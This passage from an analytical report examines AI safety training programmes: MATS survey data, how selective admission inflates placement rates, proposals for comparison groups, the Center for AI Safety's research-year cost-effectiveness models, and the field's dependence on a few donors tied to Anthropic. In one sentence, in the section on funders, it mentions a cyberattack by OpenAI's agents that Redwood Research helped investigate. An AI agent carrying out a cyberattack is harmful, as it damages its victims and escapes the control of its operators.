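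The latest alumni survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS had 446 fellows a few months later, so at least 28% of alumni must have replied. In an unsigned analysis, MATS treats the results as an upper bound, because people who are doing well are more likely to answer. The analysis also contains errors. In the text, the share working at AI safety organisations is between 50% and somewhat over 80%, depending on the cohort, but in the table it is 90% or more for most cohorts. For the most recent cohort, the table gives 94% at safety organisations and 100% at leading AI companies. The survey therefore can't be used to check the 80% claim.

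The publication figures are more useful because MATS also tracks its alumni's papers, whether or not they answer surveys. In the sixth and seventh cohorts, 39 of 53 survey respondents (74%) said they had published something since MATS. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* finds at least one paper for 113 of 148 alumni (76%) from the same cohorts. Respondents therefore don't seem to have been more likely to publish than other alumni. The tracking data are some months newer, which gave non-respondents time to catch up, but the comparison is still mildly reassuring about how representative the survey is.

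The benefits of MATS that respondents mentioned most often were better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). MATS gives the field better researchers if fellows mainly gain skills, but if they mainly gain a stronger CV and a reference, it may partly be changing which of several good applicants gets a job. Even that has some value, because it saves employers time picking out strong candidates. When a commenter raised this point, Thomas-Walters accepted it and suggested asking hiring managers what it would have cost them to find the same person.

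An earlier survey, from 2024, addressed more directly what would have happened without MATS. The response rate was 46%, and 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This combined figure is hard to interpret, since "possibly" could mean a 10% chance. The survey also found that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters sees these as the people most likely to have entered the field anyway. That is plausible, but the other 70% needed at least some money to take part.

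The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports what fellows might have done instead of MATS. The most common answer was independent alignment research without a mentor (24%), followed by working at a technology company outside alignment (21%). Another 13% might have done alignment research with a mentor. Fellows could give several answers, so up to 37% might have spent those months on alignment research anyway. These figures aren't recent, and Kidd says a new impact analysis is under way.

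### How strict selection inflates a placement rate

BlueDot offered places to 76% of its applicants in 2022, and 36% of participants were working in AI safety two years later. MATS accepts about 5% of applicants and reports a placement rate of 80%. MATS is longer and much more intensive, so it may well do more for each person. But it chooses people who were far more likely to succeed before they arrived, and comparing placement rates doesn't show how much of the difference is due to training rather than selection.

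Suppose a fellowship admits 100 able and keen people from 1,000 applicants, and 70 of them would have been working in AI safety 18 months later without it. If the fellowship raises that number to 80, it can truthfully advertise an 80% placement rate, but it has added only ten people to the field.

Comparing the fellows with all the rejected applicants would also mislead, because most of the gap in their chances of entering the field existed before the fellowship began. If 20% of the 900 rejected applicants end up in the field, the fellowship would seem to have raised people's chances by 60 percentage points, six times the real effect.

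Comparing people close to the cut-off, as the Long-Term Future Fund could have done with its applicants, would give a much more accurate estimate. If 74% of the 50 lowest-ranked fellows and 60% of the 50 highest-ranked rejected applicants were working in the field, the gap would be 14 points. That would still slightly overstate the programme's effect, because the people who just got in would be slightly stronger on average than those who just missed out. With enough data, a researcher can remove most of the remaining error with a regression discontinuity design, which plots people's outcomes against their application scores and measures the jump at the cut-off.

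The comparison works best if applicants just above and just below the cut-off are very similar, and the evidence suggests they often are. MATS found that information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. A standard coding test predicted who got in, but not how mentors rated them afterwards. These results suggest that chance largely determines how two applicants near the cut-off are ranked. Selection may still be useful overall, because MATS has no ratings for the people it rejected, who may have done much worse.

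### Nobody has published the comparison

None of the 17 programmes in Thomas-Walters's audit, which includes all five described here, has published a comparison group, whether of rejected applicants, similar people who never applied or randomly chosen controls. Only two publish the response rate for the survey behind their results, and none defined its measures of success before a cohort began. Some of the programmes with the highest placement rates explain them the least. LASR Labs, for instance, cites a rate of 90% in recruitment posts but has published no impact report.

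Thomas-Walters proposes that programmes look up past applicants who narrowly missed a place and count how many work full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Most of the information is already on LinkedIn, so nobody would need to fill in a survey. Programmes would need the applicants' consent or a documented legal basis to use old application scores for this purpose, and could add a consent tick box to future forms.

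The main practical problem is finding enough people to compare. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 14-point gap in the example by the usual statistical standard, a programme would need about 175 people in each group. ARENA would need years to reach that number alone. MATS could compare its 63 waitlisted applicants from summer 2026 with the same number of its lowest-ranked fellows, but it could only reliably detect a gap of about 23 points or more. Combining three rounds of that size would be enough to detect the 14-point gap. Mentors rank applicants separately, so MATS should compare people who applied to the same mentor. Smaller programmes would have to pool their data, which would show whether such programmes work in general but not which ones work.

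Some rejected applicants also apply again. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26% of the people who applied for summer 2026 had applied before. If Tomasz, the invented physics student, narrowly misses a place in summer and gets one in autumn, he belongs partly in both groups. Others will join a different fellowship. The comparison would then measure how much MATS adds when applicants have alternatives. That would be useful to a donor choosing between programmes, but the effect could be small even if fellowships as a whole do a lot of good.

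Someone who works with ML4Good, which runs short AI safety bootcamps, raised a different objection, that the best three participants in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined. These three would be well above the cut-off, and no rejected applicant would be a fair match for them. When another commenter raised a similar point, Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make the most difference near the cut-off. Both could be right, since a little help for an exceptional person might be worth more than a lot of help for an average one. The comparison is better suited to deciding whether a programme should expand from, say, 60 places to 70 than to deciding whether it should exist.

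Kidd argued that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers faster, not to recruit people who would otherwise have stayed out. A comparison group would also help measure this effect. If waitlisted applicants had caught up with fellows after three years, MATS could calculate how many months it had saved the fellows. For now, it relies on fellows' own estimates. In the 2024 survey, 10% said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

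Another commenter wanted MATS to choose one cohort partly by lottery among its best applicants, which would give much stronger evidence. Kidd objected that AI may reach human level within a few years, that the best mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing their own fellows, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. The objection about mentors is the strongest, because losing a mentor harms MATS more than taking a slightly weaker fellow does. But as Thomas-Walters pointed out, none of these is a reason against looking up people MATS has already rejected.

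The commenter who suggested the lottery was wary of such retrospective studies, because a programme could run one privately and publish it only if the results were favourable. Thomas-Walters recommends publishing the definitions and planned analysis beforehand, and having someone record the outcomes without knowing who took part.

Coefficient Giving may hold better evidence privately. Kidd said it has investigated MATS several times in great detail, and he expects it has done the same for its other large grantees. He thought these investigations might be better than an outside analysis, because judging this kind of work takes a lot of expertise in AI safety. Judging research may take that expertise, but counting how many rejected applicants got jobs takes much less. Other donors and prospective applicants can't see the investigations, and nobody has said whether any included a comparison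 group.

ML4Good said the audit had nudged it to publish its own impact assessment, which came out the day before it commented on the audit. The assessment gives a response rate and a full cost per outcome, but has no comparison group. ML4Good says it will aim to follow up rejected applicants for its next cohort. Kairos is building Talent Commons, a shared database of programme participants and job applicants, which it hopes can also be used to track what programmes achieve. The database could supply much of the data for a pooled study if enough rejected applicants agree to stay in it.

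## Models that compare the cost-effectiveness of programmes

In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety published models that measure the cost-effectiveness of student groups and conference workshops on the same scale. Donors can't compare the two by placement rate, because workshops don't place anyone. The center had commissioned the models to help decide which field-building programmes to prioritise, and it released the code so that other people could enter their own numbers.

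### The quality-adjusted research year

The models measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* defines one QARY as 2,000 hours of research done now by a research scientist at peak productivity and of average ability for the machine learning community. The research must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to make AI models resist inputs designed to fool them.

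The Center counts an hour of a professor's work as ten hours of a scientist's, and an hour from an engineer or a PhD student as a tenth of a scientist's hour. It rates research on trojans, which are harmful behaviours that someone has hidden in a model, as ten times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness. It rates research with little bearing on safety at zero.

A programme's score is

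QARYs per $1 million = (expected QARYs with the programme − expected QARYs without it) / cost in millions of dollars.

To get the expected QARYs, the modellers estimate how many people will take part and multiply by the average for each person, which is

*s* × *a* × the sum, over the next 60 years, of (*h* × *r* × *p* × *d* × *q*).

- *s* combines the person's chances of becoming a scientist, professor or engineer with the weight for each job
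- *a* is their research ability
- *h* is the share of a full working year they spend on research
- *r* is the relevance of that research
- *p* is their productivity compared with the peak of their career
- *d* is the discount for research done later
- *q* is the chance that they are still working in AI

The discount is 20% a year, so research that starts in one year is worth 0.8 of the same research today, and research that starts in eight years is worth about 0.17.

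This is more ambitious than a cost per researcher, such as Arb's estimate for AI Safety Camp, because it also accounts for how good the researchers are, what they study and when. Bergal's multiplier argument uses the same subtraction but has far fewer terms.

### A worked example

Suppose a fellowship costs $500,000, admits 50 students, and raises the share of them who become research scientists studying trojans from 20% to 30%. The rest do nothing relevant to safety, with or without the fellowship.

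Each new scientist starts work in four years and continues for 30. The first of those years counts as 0.8⁴ = 0.41 of a year today, the next as 0.33, and all 30 add up to about two. If low early productivity and the chance of leaving AI together halve this, the total is one. The scientists have average ability, so *a* is 1, and trojans research has a relevance of 10. Each scientist is therefore worth 1 × 1 × 10 = 10 QARYs.

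With the fellowship, the students produce 50 × 0.30 × 10 = 150 QARYs. Without it, they would produce 50 × 0.20 × 10 = 100. The fellowship therefore adds 50 QARYs for $500,000, or 100 per $1 million.

Now change only the share who would have entered the field anyway.

| Would have entered anyway | Scientists added | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | 150 | 300 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 200 |
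| 20% | 5 | 50 | 100 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 25 | 50 |
| 29% | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |

Raising this figure from 20% to 29% cuts the score by nine-tenths, even though 15 of the fellowship's 50 alumni would be working in the field in either case. None of the programmes in Thomas-Walters's audit has published a comparison group, which would help to estimate the figure.

The Center's own introductory example uses a different counterfactual. A $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates, each of whom has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist whether or not they take part. The programme only leads them to study adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant. Over 58 years, without discounting, that comes to 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million. If half of them would have chosen adversarial robustness anyway, the score would halve.

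### Scores for seven programmes

The Center modelled four programmes for students. The Atlas Fellowship gave selected high school students a scholarship and a ten-day residential programme, mainly about rationality. A summer course, which the Center had already discontinued, taught machine learning safety to undergraduates. The third programme was a student group, modelled as a composite of expensive, intensive groups at top universities. The fourth paid undergraduates stipends to do safety research.

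The other three were for professionals and took place at major machine learning conferences. They were a competition to detect trojans, a social event at NeurIPS and a workshop there that awarded prizes for papers.

For comparison, the Center also modelled two ways of paying for research directly: employing a scientist for a year and supporting a PhD student for five years. It assumed that both people would study trojans instead of something irrelevant, and that they were ten times as able as the average researcher.

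| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Baseline: one scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Baseline: one PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
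| Summer course | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

Readers were puzzled that one scientist could produce 84 research years in a year. The modellers explained that tenfold advantages in both ability and relevance multiply to 100, which discounting and slightly imperfect productivity reduce to 84. The PhD student starts from the same 100 but is only about half as productive and counts as a tenth of a scientist, and the later years of the PhD are discounted.

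The modellers added the factors for the student programmes in stages. Each column below includes the factors in the columns to its left, and the figures are QARYs per $1 million.

| Programme | Cost and number of students | Chance of a research career | Ability and relevance | Productivity, leaving AI and discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate stipends | 560 | 2,600 | 18,000 | 340 |
| Student group | 520 | 470 | 2,800 | 140 |
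| Summer course | 190 | 270 | 1,000 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship | 15 | 39 | 340 | 4.7 |

Stipends score well at every stage. Atlas starts far behind because of its high cost per student, and stays behind. The summer course scores lower because the modellers thought it did little to change what its students would go on to study. In the last column, the student group's score falls by a factor of about 20 and Atlas's by about 70, because the group includes PhD students who are already doing research, while Atlas's students were still at school.

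The professional events score highly because they were cheap and reached people who were already researchers. The social event cost about $15 per person, the workshop about $200 and the competition about $300. The effects on each person are tiny. For instance, the modellers assumed that the competition raised the average relevance of scientists' later research from 5.05 to 5.15. But these effects add up over several hundred people, especially if some of them are professors, whose time counts tenfold.

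These scores are averages, whereas a donor wants to know what the next dollar would do. The social scores nearly nine times as high as the workshop, but nobody could spend $1 million on socials at one conference. The Center also modelled the workshop with $75,000 less in prizes, which raised its score from 3,300 to 7,000 QARYs per $1 million. The prizes still add 110 QARYs for their $75,000, or about 1,500 per $1 million. That is higher than the scores for the competition, both baselines and all the student programmes, so cutting the prizes makes sense only if the Center has a better use for the money.

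### The discount rate

With a 20% annual discount, a research career that starts today and never ends is worth no more than five years of work done now. If an undergraduate will finish a PhD in eight years, their whole career after that is worth less than one year of work by an equally able scientist today. This is a large part of why the models rate the professional programmes as more cost-effective.

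The modellers chose a rate of 20% because new research subjects often grow exponentially, and the first few people in a subject can do a lot to shape it. They thought that if mechanistic interpretability had begun a year earlier, it might now have 20% more researchers. They also considered 30% plausible, and noted that a belief in short AI timelines would raise the rate.

They also acknowledged the opposite view, that the most useful safety research will need more advanced models and better concepts than exist today. For someone who thinks research gains 20% in value with each year of delay, less than three months of research in eight years' time is worth as much as a year of research now. At the Center's discount rate, it would take six years of research at that later date to match a year now. If the discount rate is low enough (a negative rate means that later research is worth more), undergraduate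 stipends become the best programme.

The rate matters much less when comparing programmes of the same kind. It doesn't change the ranking of the three professional programmes. Among the student programmes, it mainly affects the ranking of the student group, which comes first at very high rates and joint last at very low ones. The models are therefore more useful to a donor choosing between a student group and a summer course than to one choosing between a student group and a workshop.

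### Where the inputs came from

The modellers describe their work as a starting point for discussion and the inputs as first-pass guesses. They asked people who ran such programmes for most of the inputs, and these people often answered after "a short moment of thought". The modellers then adjusted the answers to make them consistent and to reconcile them with the views of the Center's staff. The organisers of Atlas were too busy to take part, so the modellers tried to be generous to Atlas wherever they were very unsure.

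To estimate how the workshop changed the relevance of participants' research, the modellers asked practitioners which subjects they thought participants had worked on before and afterwards, then applied the Center's ratings of those subjects. One reader replied that this might be a fine way for an organisation to turn its intuitions into decisions but was not obviously much use to anyone else. The modellers agreed that the process was far from perfect and said they would rather survey participants before and after the workshop.

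They also argued that the comparisons between professional programmes don't depend heavily on these guesses, because the assumed effects on relevance differ by a factor of only about two, while costs per participant differ by a factor of about 20. This is true of the numbers they chose, but nobody had measured how much the workshop or the social changed people's research. If the workshop changed it 100 times as much as the social did, the workshop would be much more cost-effective.

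Some of the results are odd, such as the one for the social. The event cost $5,200, but at the baseline's rate its 150 QARYs are worth about $890,000 of scientists' salaries. A reader who ran the code found that this came to about half a QARY per attendee, and the modellers had counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes as an attendee. The weight for professors explains some of this. The reader also found that the code divided the total effect by 400 attendees, although the simulated average was about 312. This may be a mistake, but its effect is small compared with the uncertainty about whether an evening's conversation changes anyone's research at all.

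Another reader of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* couldn't find the baseline researchers' tenfold ability factor in the code. Every ability setting they checked was one, as was the average when they ran the models. Nobody seems to have answered them. The published figure of 84 fits the modellers' explanation, so the factor may enter the calculation somewhere else. If it were missing, the scientist's score would fall from 170 to 17 per $1 million, slightly below the summer course. Whether field-building beats funding research directly therefore depends a good deal on how exceptional a researcher the donor could find.

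When the modellers varied some of the other inputs, the scores mostly moved by less than a factor of three. They call these changes sizeable, but the changes raised or lowered students' job prospects by only about a third. The scores are much more sensitive to relevance. The modellers found that switching between two plausible views about it could change a programme's estimated impact by a factor of 1,000, while the best and worst student programmes differ by a factor of only about 70.

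Some of this would cancel out in a comparison between programmes that send people into the same kind of research, but not between programmes that promote different subjects. The Center modelled a version of the trojan competition about power aversion, which means training AI systems not to seek power. It rates this subject at 100, compared with 10 for trojans. The score rises from 390 to 9,900 per $1 million, mostly because of that rating.

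The Center was also judging its own work, since it ran the summer course and counted the workshop and the competition as part of its portfolio. The summer course has the second-worst score in the table, so the Center doesn't seem to have used the models to flatter itself. Bias is more likely to come from the ratings. The Center ran a competition about trojans because it thought trojans were important, then credited the competition for that importance. A funder who considered trojans no more relevant than adversarial robustness would give the competition about a tenth of the Center's score.

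The modellers proposed a better method for future assessments that would compare participants' research before and after a programme with that of similar people who didn't take part. They published the models more than three years ago, and most of the evidence would be in public lists of papers, so someone could check what the workshop's several hundred participants went on to study without asking them.

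### What the scores leave out

QARYs measure only technical research, so a programme that trained politicians, lobbyists or military officers would score zero, however much they did for AI safety. The modellers call this the unit's most important limitation and suggest setting an exchange rate between QARYs and other goals. For the same reason, they caution against judging the Atlas fellowship by its low score, since it had broader aims than producing safety researchers. QARYs would also undervalue most of the programmes described earlier, which send some participants into policy, operations or field-building.

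The models also leave out interactions between programmes. A student group might make a summer course more useful by sending it better-prepared students, or less useful by teaching those students the same material first.

These models don't account for the harm a programme could do by sending people to work on AI capabilities, because they value the least useful research at zero. The formula could include this harm by giving such work a negative relevance, but someone would have to choose the number. In the discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a commenter from MATS guessed that a programme would break even if it produced one typical safety researcher for every 100 capabilities researchers, though one for every ten also seemed reasonable. About eight MATS alumni worked in safety for every one in capabilities.

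Suppose the fellowship in the worked example adds five safety researchers and one capabilities researcher. If the capabilities researcher does a hundredth as much harm as a safety researcher does good, the net gain is equivalent to 4.99 safety researchers. If the harm equals the good, the gain is four. A critic who thinks the capabilities researcher does five times as much harm as each safety researcher does good would put the net gain at zero. The calculation makes clear that the disagreement is about the size of this harm, but it can't determine which estimate is right.

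### Manifund's price for a minute of video

Manifund has tried a narrower version of the same idea. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Chen (2025) compared channels by "quality-adjusted viewer minutes" per dollar. They started with videos because views are public, and hoped to extend the comparison to policy work, research and training programmes such as MATS.

One model compares videos by multiplying the minutes people spend watching by three ratings. The first is for the audience, with a random person scoring 1 and someone influential or at a turning point in their career scoring more. The second is for how well the video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles. The third is for how far the donor agrees with the message, and it runs from −1 to 1 to allow for videos that do harm.

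Good channels scored about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar, while paying people the global average income to watch would buy about 10 and promoting existing videos on YouTube about eight. Much of that gap comes from the ratings. Abramovitch and Chen estimated that Miles's videos had cost about $1 million over ten years and received 31.6 million minutes of viewing, or about 32 minutes per dollar. They rated his audience at 12, partly because several people said they had careers in AI safety thanks to his videos. Such reports are some evidence of impact, but using them in the ratings also favours creators who started earlier.

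Publishing the model quickly exposed mistakes. One creator said the figures for his short videos understated viewing time by a factor of ten and listed costs of $24,000 instead of $8,000. His corrections raised his score from 18 to 389, which would be above the range for good channels. He also thought that podcast audiences watched a much smaller share of each episode than the model assumed, and that some podcasts had paid for their views. He objected to the low ranking of Rational Animations, which had the most views. The response was that the channel had spent about $4.4 million, more than all the others combined, and ranked eighth even before the quality ratings were applied.

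A unit like this lets a donor compare two channels that make the same kind of content. It doesn't show how many viewer minutes it takes to produce a career, so a donor can't use it to choose between a channel and a fellowship. It also measures the average value of past spending, but Abramovitch says he would rather know what the next dollar would do.

### Whether funders use these numbers

Longview uses some cost-effectiveness estimates, as the Long-Term Future Fund did, but Coefficient Giving's public case for field-building relies mostly on surveys and personal stories. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its staff instead cite private information about grantees and what they have learned from watching hundreds of AI grants since 2015. The staff may also have cost-effectiveness models, but donors can't inspect them.

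The Center for AI Safety said in 2023 that its models had helped it evaluate programmes. A reader later asked whether the models had changed its choice of programmes and whether it still used the approach, but doesn't appear to have received an answer.

Manifund's effort also did not grow into the broader comparison it had planned. In April 2026, someone asked for an update on the rough estimates Chen had promised in the replies to Trazzi. Chen pointed to the YouTube analysis and said Manifund had nothing else of the kind in progress. He still wanted more of this work done, and said the people behind grantmaking.ai were looking for someone to do it at scale.

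Another reason funders don't make cost-effectiveness estimates, according to Claire Zabel, is that fewer small and medium-sized donors would respond to them in AI safety than in global health.

The same discussion contains a small example of how publishing a model can help. Michael Dickens had compared AnimalHarmBench, a project meant to improve how AI systems treat animals, with ordinary animal advocacy, using inputs he described as extremely made up. Within hours of his mentioning the comparison, a commenter put the project's cost at about $30,000, roughly a tenth of what he had assumed. If his estimate of the benefit was right, the project was about ten times as cost-effective as he had calculated.

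## Dependence on a few large donors

Most of the money behind these programmes comes from a few people who made their fortunes in technology. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who are married, supply most of Coefficient Giving's budget. In late 2025 Moskovitz had about $11 billion, according to Forbes India, and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, had roughly another $10 billion. They had additional money in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that donors pay into and later recommend grants from. Jaan Tallinn is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Moskovitz and Tallinn were also early investors in the AI company Anthropic. Moskovitz joined its $124 million funding round in 2021, and *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* lists Tallinn among its first backers.

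Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the OpenAI Foundation account for about 70% of the AI safety grants expected in 2026, according to Manifund's figures. The OpenAI Foundation's money also depends on an AI company.

If Tomasz, the hypothetical physics student, gets a career grant from BlueDot, the money probably came from Good Ventures, which gave it to BlueDot on Coefficient Giving's recommendation. If Good Ventures cut its funding, Tomasz wouldn't be affected straight away, because BlueDot has three years of general support from 2025 and could keep paying grants for a while. The people who applied after that money ran out would lose most.

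The damage also spreads to people who never dealt with the donor. Suppose two funds each have 100 applicants and pay for 100 stipends, and one of them closes. If its applicants are as good as the other fund's and all apply there instead, 200 people compete for 100 stipends. About 50 of the surviving fund's original applicants would then miss out on stipends they would otherwise have received.

### The FTX Future Fund

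Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, launched the Future Fund in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year. Nick Beckstead, the Long-Term Future Fund's first manager, ran it. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, nearly four times what the Long-Term Future Fund granted in its entire existence.

Most of those 262 came through a regranting programme, which gave dozens of outsiders their own budgets or let them recommend grants. All the money, however, came from one company, FTX. When it failed in November, every regrantor's budget disappeared at once. The Future Fund's staff resigned together and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants.

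Some grantees had already hired people or left jobs. Open Philanthropy invited them to apply for emergency support, but paused most of its new longtermist commitments while it worked out how much money the field had lost. Nonlinear, a small non-profit, offered bridging grants to people who needed modest sums quickly. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar for funding that month and ran short of money itself in 2023. AI Safety Support, which had received nearly half of its first $425,000 from the Future Fund, stopped its services the following summer.

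Recipients who had already been paid could also have to return the money, because bankruptcy law lets the administrators of a failed company recover some of the payments it made before it collapsed, including gifts. Effective Ventures, then the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to return about $26.8 million, all it had received from FTX in 2022. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

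### Good Ventures leaves some areas

In June 2024 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures, which still had plenty of money, would stop funding several areas. These included research on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally, wild animal and invertebrate welfare, and rationalist community-building. Moskovitz explained that grants used up his attention and reputation as well as his money. Open Philanthropy's staff could still recommend this work to other donors, but few of them were nearly as rich.

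Other funders filled some of the gap. In 2025, Longview, Macroscopic and the Navigation Fund started a joint programme on AI sentience that included fellowships for people changing career. But Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and had relied heavily on Open Philanthropy, had to appeal to its readers for millions of dollars.

The head of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research in an area that Good Ventures stopped funding, told the Associated Press in November 2026 that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. He also sees a large role for midsize donors, according to the report, which KSL published as *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

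The withdrawal was small compared with the growth in other areas, and it didn't show in Open Philanthropy's total AI safety spending, which more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. But researchers whose subject had just lost its main funder couldn't use grants meant for other subjects.

### What Anthropic's staff may give

Anthropic's staff could soon give far more than Moskovitz and Tuna. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion by selling about 980 million shares at $83 each, and sold another $26 billion of shares privately to six companies, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026) puts the company's value at about $1.5 trillion. Excluding shares Anthropic has yet to issue, it was worth about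 $1.1 trillion.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. KSL values this pledge at $112 billion at the offer price. In early 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated it at $37.8 billion. The pledge's estimated value therefore roughly tripled in less than a year, although the share pledged stayed the same.

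The other large sums come from Anthropic and its staff's donations. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. It also adds three shares for each share a longer-serving employee gives to charity, and one for each share a newer employee gives. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports TechCrunch's estimates of what these contributions could be worth.

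| Source | Possible value | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge | $112 billion | The founders keeping a voluntary promise |
| Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion | What the company chooses to fund |
| Company match | $53 billion | Staff making the donations they pledged |
| Staff pledges | $23 billion | Staff keeping their pledges |

The rows shouldn't be added together because the staff pledges may include some of the founders' own shares, and because TechCrunch valued the Public Benefit Fund at about $95 a share, while the $112 billion figure is based on $83. If TechCrunch used $95 throughout, the total of its three estimates falls from $156 billion to $136 billion at the $83 offer price.

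The match makes the total depend heavily on a few donors. The $53 billion is about 2.3 times the $23 billion, which implies roughly two-thirds of the pledged shares belong to people who qualify for the three-to-one rate. If one of them decides against a $1 million donation, charities lose $4 million.

Some of this money is fairly secure. Cory Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic told investors it had reserved more than 550 million shares for its match, and that it has recorded a non-cash expense for its charitable giving. The founders' pledge is weaker because they can withdraw it, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. The article also cites a Financial Times count of more than 60 current and former employees who have pledged at least 10% of their income through Giving What We Can. Anthropic has 5,300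 employees, so formal pledgers are a small minority, though they may include some of the richest.

Most of the shares can't reach a charity yet. The Tech Portal reports that most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell, until mid-May 2027, and the co-founders up to a year. Employees other than the co-founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day. Head Topics' copy of an NPR report, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, puts the staff's combined equity at $232 billion, so they could have sold up to $23 billion, or about $9 billion if the estimate includes the co-founders. Some will probably put the proceeds into donor-advised funds, where the money can stay for years.

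Nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety, let alone to training people for it. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of it will go to organisations connected with effective altruism and to AI safety research. But effective altruists also fund global health and animal welfare, and the Public Benefit Fund's first commitment was $200 million to study AI's effects on workers. The US Treasury Secretary said one co-founder would give to a savings scheme for American children.

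If the founders gave even a tenth of their $112 billion to AI safety over ten years, the field would receive $1.1 billion a year from them, about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to commit to it in 2026.

### Do donors with AI wealth avoid AI's critics?

Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development. Transformer reports that she has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer thinks it reasonable to suspect that little of the money from Anthropic shares will go to PauseAI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also opposes the race to build more powerful systems. Transformer published the accusation even though Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

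Open Philanthropy and Anthropic have close personal ties. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) describes his making the same move after almost seven years at the funder.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* claims more broadly that safety groups hold back from criticising Anthropic for fear of losing money or jobs. It describes Anthropic's leadership as roughly the sole funder of the field. That isn't true of grants made so far, since Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the known total for 2025, and Moskovitz and Tuna invested in Anthropic but don't run it. The description could become much more accurate once Anthropic's staff can sell their shares.

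Moskovitz and Tuna say they moved their Anthropic stake to a non-profit in early 2025. Tuna told Forbes India that this would return any large profit to philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". On the day of Anthropic's listing, Moskovitz said in a statement to the New York Times that the company and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing" (quoted in Jacobine, 2026, *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*).

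Moskovitz's statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that he wants to protect Anthropic from criticism. Moving the couple's stake to a non-profit is weaker evidence against a conflict of interest. The couple won't get richer if Anthropic does well, but their philanthropy still has more to give away when the share price rises. The non-profit could end this conflict by selling the stake, but outsiders can't check whether it has because the couple's spokesman wouldn't name the non-profit.

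The grant records are evidence against the strongest version of the accusation. Tallinn was an early Anthropic investor, yet in 2025 the fund he mainly finances recommended $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and $200,000 for AI Safety Camp, whose projects have included campaigns to slow AI down. The Center for AI Safety received $433,911 from the same fund's speculators and later led a public statement that calls Anthropic reckless and now has more than 1,000 signatories.

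Coefficient Giving's record is harder to interpret. It turned down AI Safety Camp, though Rose denied that the organisers' protests were a reason. A funder protecting Anthropic would probably have rejected the camp, but so would one that doubted its value. Coefficient Giving also funds Redwood Research, which helped investigate a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI requested that investigation and is Anthropic's main rival, so the funding doesn't show how Coefficient Giving would treat a critic of Anthropic. Some of Moskovitz's money may also have reached AI Safety Camp in 2026, because he helped pay for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, which recommended another grant for the camp.

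Researchers could now run a better test by comparing grant renewal rates over the next two years between organisations whose leaders signed the November statement and similar organisations whose leaders didn't. This would still miss critics who kept quiet because they expected to lose money. It would also miss much of what Anthropic's staff give, because donor-advised funds usually don't publish whose money paid for a grant.

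The match makes it harder for organisations that check Anthropic's safety claims to stay financially independent of the company. Anthropic's safety policy recommends outside reviewers and requires them to have no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky has pointed out that Anthropic employees could become major donors to these non-profits. If a longer-serving employee gives a reviewer $1 million in shares, Anthropic adds $3 million in shares of its own. Three-quarters of the donation then comes from Anthropic, and unless the shares pass through a donor-advised fund, the reviewer owns Anthropic stock until it sells them. Reviewers could refuse matched gifts, but they would lose most of the money.

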